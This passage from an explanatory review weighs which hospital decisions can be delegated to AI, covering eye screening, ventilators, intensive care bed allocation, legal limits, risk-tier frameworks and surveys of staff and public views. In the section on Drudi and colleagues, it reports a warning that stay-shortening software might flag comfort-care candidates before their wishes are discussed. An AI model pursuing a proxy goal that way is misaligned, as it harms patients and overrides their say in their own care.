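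The UK test comes closest to addressing whether the specialist made a decision, but applying it depends on someone finding out that the specialist spent only five seconds on the case. A refused patient would see only that a consultant had confirmed the decision, so they would have no obvious reason to complain about automation. The hospital holds the logs that could show how short the review was, but it has little incentive to look for evidence that its own process was unlawful.

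These rules can also favour a hospital that is less honest about how much it relies on the program. A European hospital that openly let the program allocate beds would need a law authorising it, with safeguards for every patient. If it instead paid a specialist to click "confirm" and followed the program in 1,196 of 1,200 cases, it could claim that Article 22 didn't apply.

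## Rules proposed for dividing decisions between AI and clinicians

The law prohibits some arrangements but leaves hospitals largely free to choose which decisions to hand over to AI. Several groups of researchers have proposed rules for that choice, mostly by sorting tasks according to how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. None of the four discussed below has shown that its rules make patients safer.

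### The cases side by side

The last column uses Liu and Liu's levels.

| Decision | Checkable answer? | Reversible? | Time available | Value judgement | Fallback to a person | Autonomy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative eye-screening result | Yes, experts can grade the same eye | Usually, at the next yearly test | Days | Small, in setting the threshold | Specialist sees flagged and unreadable cases | A3 |
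| Clearing a low-risk mammogram | Partly, as some missed cancers appear years later | Sometimes | Days | Moderate, weighing missed cancers against false alarms | Radiologists read the rest | None known in routine care |
| Renewing a prescription | Partly, as doctors disagree | Depends on the drug | Hours to days | Small | Doctor takes cases outside the rules | A2, with A3 planned |
| First acne prescription | Partly | Usually, by stopping the cream | Days | Small | Doctor takes excluded patients | A2, with A3 planned |
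| Adjusting a ventilator | Oxygen within minutes, lung injury much later | Usually, for each small change | Seconds | Small, once a clinician sets targets | Nurse nearby | A3, arguably A4 |
| Allocating an intensive care bed | No, nobody sees what the other choice would have led to | Often not | Minutes to hours | Large | Second specialist, if one is on call | A1 at most |

Eye screening and intensive care triage differ in every column of the table, so almost any rule would separate them. Ventilator adjustment is a harder test of a rule because the patients are critically ill but the mistakes are mostly small, visible and quick to correct.

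### Three tiers for language models in intensive care

Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, ask three questions about each use of a language model. Could an error directly harm the patient? Could staff reverse the decision? Does acting on the output require a clinician's independent judgement? The answers place the task in one of three tiers:

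- **Tier 1** includes drafting discharge summaries and teaching materials. A clinician checks the draft before using it.
- **Tier 2** includes summarising a complicated case before a ward round. The output may inform a clinician's reasoning but not direct treatment, and someone must check it against the record.
- **Tier 3** includes drug doses, ventilator settings, prognosis, triage and end-of-life decisions. Hospitals should use language models for these only in formally supervised research or pilots.

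The researchers also warn of "tier creep". A doctor might ask a model to tidy up a handover note, then ask why the patient's blood pressure is falling, and begin treatment based on the answer. The conversation would then have moved out of Tier 1 without anyone deciding that it should. The same could happen with the bed-management agent if a specialist treated its case summaries as a reason to prefer one patient over another.

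The six researchers agreed on the tiers by discussion and describe the scheme as hypothesis-generating. Even Tier 1 requires a clinician's review, so the scheme can't identify decisions that AI could take alone. It covers only language models, so it doesn't rule out the formula-based ventilators that hospitals already use. If it were extended beyond language models, it would classify these ventilators badly, because it puts ventilator settings in the same tier as triage.

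Tier 3 also combines clinical decisions, such as drug dosing, with ethical ones, such as whether a hospital should save the most lives or the most years of life. Devanand and colleagues justify the tier partly by what current models have been shown to do safely, and their literature search ended in January 2025. Good trials of a newer model could justify moving some drug dosing to a lower tier, but no trial could settle the ethical questions.

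### Risk that changes with the patient

A fixed risk tier can't account for a patient getting worse. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, propose reassessing the risk level based on the patient's condition, any missing information and the consequences of a mistake.

At low risk, software could flag a missing follow-up appointment automatically. At medium risk, it could suggest an overdue kidney test, but a clinician would have to confirm the suggestion. Diagnosis and changes of medication are high-risk and would need a human in the loop, while emergencies such as shock would need a human in command. The medium and high levels are hard to tell apart, since a clinician who has to confirm a suggestion is already in the loop.

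More usefully, a decision's risk level can rise with the patient's condition. Booking a follow-up visit is usually low-risk, but not if the patient's kidney function is worsening or their blood pressure has recently dropped. The software should also withhold or downgrade a recommendation when essential data are missing. For example, it shouldn't recommend a higher dose of a drug that can raise potassium without recent potassium and kidney results.

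Under this rule, new swelling in one leg would stop an agent from booking a routine ultrasound for the following week. In Utah, an apixaban renewal might have to wait for a recent kidney test result.

The scheme works badly for patients whose danger signs are not in the data. Someone who doesn't mention new breathlessness is still rated low risk, and so is a woman who asks for acne cream without knowing that she is pregnant. Zhu and colleagues have not built the system. They want developers to test it first on old cases, revealing the information in the order it originally arrived, and then alongside real care without showing clinicians the results.

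### Four risk tiers for AI agents

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four tiers: R0 for administration, R1 for giving patients information, R2 for supporting clinical decisions, and R3 for direct intervention or time-critical action. It combines these with its own autonomy scale, which differs from Liu and Liu's and runs from agents that only make suggestions to agents that carry out several steps without approval.

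The recommended safeguards for the most autonomous agents are a narrow set of tasks, real-time supervision, an immediate way to stop the agent, complete logs and incident reports. Real-time supervision suits an AI that controls a ventilator, but it does little for one that issues a negative eye-screening result. That result is final within seconds, and an error may not be found until the next test.

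Their table pairs the most autonomous agents only with tiers R2 and R3, presumably because acting alone makes an agent riskier. The table probably isn't a list of permissions, since it would then let an agent treat patients alone but not book rooms alone. If the tier does depend partly on the agent's autonomy, a hospital can't use the tier by itself to decide how much autonomy to allow.

The tiers are most misleading for administrative tasks. Booking the ultrasound and marking a bed as awaiting cleaning both look like R0, but a week's delay to the scan could be fatal, and marking the bed that way could keep a patient out of intensive care. The eye test also fits R2 poorly, because R2 assumes that the software supports a clinician's decision, and no clinician makes one when the result is negative.

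Any rule for agents also has little evidence from practice to support it. Of the 223 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only six were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies in live clinical settings.

### Delegating some cases and not others

Jia and colleagues propose assigning each case within a task separately instead of giving the whole task one tier. Each case goes to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who sees the AI's result. The choice depends on six factors: the type of task, the clinical context, how critical the decision is, the AI's confidence, the AI's known weaknesses, and people's known weaknesses.

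Their example is COBIx, software that examines biopsies from the large bowel, 30–40% of which are normal. They suggest the following procedure:

1. Poor-quality slides, and slides containing other tissue, go to a pathologist.
2. So do cases in which the patient's history suggests a disease that COBIx has not learned to detect, such as graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted cells attack the patient's own tissues.
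3. COBIx labels the remaining slides as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, with a confidence score.
4. A pathologist reviews every abnormal or uncertain result.
5. The AI alone reports a confident normal result, but only if the doctor who took the biopsy also saw nothing abnormal in the bowel.

The last step provides an independent check on the AI and adds almost no work, because the doctor has already looked. The check works less well for diseases that both the doctor and the AI can miss. For example, microscopic colitis is an inflammation that often leaves the bowel looking normal to the doctor, so the software would have to detect it without the doctor's help.

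IDx-DR already follows much the same pattern, since only its negative results go unreviewed. Jia and colleagues overlooked it when they wrote in 2025 that no device had approval for autonomous use.

Their criteria are less convincing in intensive care, which they consider less suitable for delegation because patients vary and need real-time adjustments. But the need for constant adjustment is the main reason to automate ventilators.

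They acknowledge that normal cases are usually the quickest to read, so delegating 40% of cases removes much less than 40% of the work. They also note that trainees learn from normal cases, and that pathologists who rarely see one might begin to overdiagnose disease.

### Comparing the cost of errors with the cost of review

All four schemes leave open how much safer review must make a decision to be worth its cost. A simple test uses four quantities. Let *a* be the AI's error rate when it acts alone, *r* the error rate after a person reviews its output, *L* the average loss from an error, and *D* the cost of reviewing one case, including any harm from the delay. Review prevents *a* − *r* errors per case, so delegation is favoured when:

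(*a* − *r*) × *L* < *D*

The figures below are invented, and put the losses in pounds so that they can be compared.

| | Screening image | Refusal of an intensive care bed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the AI alone, *a* | 1% | 10% |
| Error rate after review, *r* | 0.6% | 7% |
| Loss per error, *L* | £1,000 | £500,000 |
| Cost of review, *D* | £10 | £2,000 |
| Loss that review prevents, (*a* − *r*) × *L* | £4 | £15,000 |
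| Favoured | Delegation | Review |

The loss for the screening image is low because the next test would catch most missed cases. Dividing *D* by *L* gives the share of cases in which review must prevent an error to offset *D*. For the image, this is one in 100, so a reviewer would have to correct every mistake the AI makes just to reach that threshold. For the bed, it is one in 250.

The harm from delay can outweigh the benefit of review. If waiting for a specialist caused £20,000 worth of harm on average, the same review of bed refusals would no longer be worthwhile. For a ventilator that adjusts with each breath, the delay alone rules out having a clinician approve every change.

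If reviewers make a system less accurate, as the physicians did with CORA, then *a* − *r* is negative and the test favours delegation no matter how serious the errors are. A larger *L* makes their review more harmful.

### What the calculation leaves out

The test assumes that the error rate, *a*, is known. If a developer finds three errors in 300 images, the estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be 2.9%. At that higher rate, if reviewers still corrected two errors in five, review would prevent £11.60 of loss per image, more than its £10 cost. For bed refusals, nobody can measure *a* properly, because no one knows how a refused patient would have done in intensive care.

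The test also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A hospital pays for the reviewer's time, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake. An insurer may save money when its software wrongly denies a claim. If the organisation that buys the software also estimates *L*, it has a reason to choose a low figure.

The test also cannot settle a dispute about values. When the three patients compete for one bed, giving it to A is correct if the rule counts years of life saved but wrong if it counts lives saved, so *a* has no definite value until the hospital chooses a rule.

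The test also leaves out accountability. If a specialist examines a patient and agrees with the software, the test counts the review as wasted because it prevented no error. But the family may still need someone who can explain the refusal and has the power to change it. A hospital could assign a value to this and subtract it from *D*, but the figure would be arbitrary, and Article 22 of the GDPR makes no exception for cases where the calculation favours automation.

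### What intensive care staff and data scientists prefer

For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (2024), Bienefeld, Keller and Grote surveyed 19 data scientists over three rounds and interviewed 61 intensive care doctors and nurses about six tasks. Both groups favoured full automation only for monitoring patient data. They wanted AI to do much of the documentation and data analysis with human input, and to assist with diagnosis and prescribing while people stayed in charge. Both groups rejected using AI to interact with patients.

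By the last round, 72.7% of the data scientists supported full automation of monitoring. They split 53% to 47% on whether AI should have any role in diagnosis, while the clinicians welcomed its help if they kept the final decision. Several published percentages fit 11 respondents better than 19, so some experts may not have answered every question.

One doctor thought it would be "too dangerous" for a system to start treatment directly. Closed-loop ventilators already change treatment on their own, but only after a clinician has started it and set the limits. A nurse objected that automated monitoring doubles the work if staff must constantly watch it.

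Contrary to most oversight rules, Bienefeld and colleagues suggest considering full automation if an AI is at least as reliable as people but clinicians can't understand or control it well enough to supervise it. This fits the eye test, whose results a family doctor can't check. If the AI is less reliable than people, they advise either not relying on it or moving accountability away from the clinician. In a second study, *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions in Critical Care* (2025), the same researchers predict that automated monitoring could free nurses to leave the bedside, but warn that experienced staff might lose skills.

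Drudi, Matta and colleagues reject autonomy in intensive care more broadly. In *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, they want AI to summarise records, watch for deterioration, forecast responses to treatment and identify subgroups of patients, while clinicians make the decisions. They warn that software designed to shorten hospital stays might learn that patients who move to comfort care have the shortest stays, and start flagging similar patients before anyone has discussed their wishes. This is a strong argument against a badly chosen goal, but a doctor under pressure to free beds could pursue the same goal.

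### What patients and the public want

In March and April 2026, the Health Foundation, a British charity, held workshops with members of the public in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The workshops had 78 participants, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. Participants ranked accuracy highest and generally expected AI to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They also wanted human oversight, especially of higher-risk uses such as diagnosis, and accepted lighter rules for administration. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* that public support depends on accuracy and oversight.

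These two demands conflict if review makes a system less accurate, and the published summaries don't show which one people would give up. Confidence in doctors also has limits. In a poll reported in King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, 58% of respondents trusted a doctor more than AI to predict who was most at risk of a stroke, but only 45% did when the doctor was at the end of a long shift.

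Some groups want firmer limits on AI. In the engagement report of the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, people with learning disabilities set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions, and unpaid carers doubted that AI could grasp emotional context. Participants across the groups judged AI by criteria close to those in the researchers' schemes: the consequences of an error, who it would affect, and whether anyone could detect and correct it.

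Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK, most of them from marginalised groups, about a prototype that assesses emergency patients. A practitioner then approves, changes or rejects its findings. The participants were cautiously optimistic, but all had concerns, including bias, loss of autonomy and worse standards of care. Keeping a practitioner in charge therefore didn't remove their worries, although a study this small can't show how common such worries are.

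### The case against compulsory review

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, human correction is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". If they are right, requiring human review in such cases could lead to avoidable deaths.

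Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better alone but worsened them when the AI was better alone. It also describes a separate comparison in which OpenAI's o3, which is weaker than today's models, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases.

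The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Two of its authors have a financial stake in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The meta-analysis averages over many ways of combining people and AI, so it doesn't rule out the review of selected cases that Jia and colleagues propose. The essay's argument concerns tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. It is stronger for prescription renewals than for allocating intensive care beds, because better diagnosis wouldn't settle which patient should come first.

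The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may well be right about what patients want, but that doesn't refute the evidence on accuracy.

Not all critics of weak human review want autonomous AI. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure and automation bias often reduce oversight to cursory approval. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, cites growing evidence that clinicians are poorly prepared to carry final responsibility. In an interview with Michigan Law, he recommended deciding what the human in the loop is there to do, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking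 whether it is correct. A specialist who can't improve on a survival prediction may still be the right person to ask what the patient wants, choose who gets an intensive care bed and explain that choice to the family.
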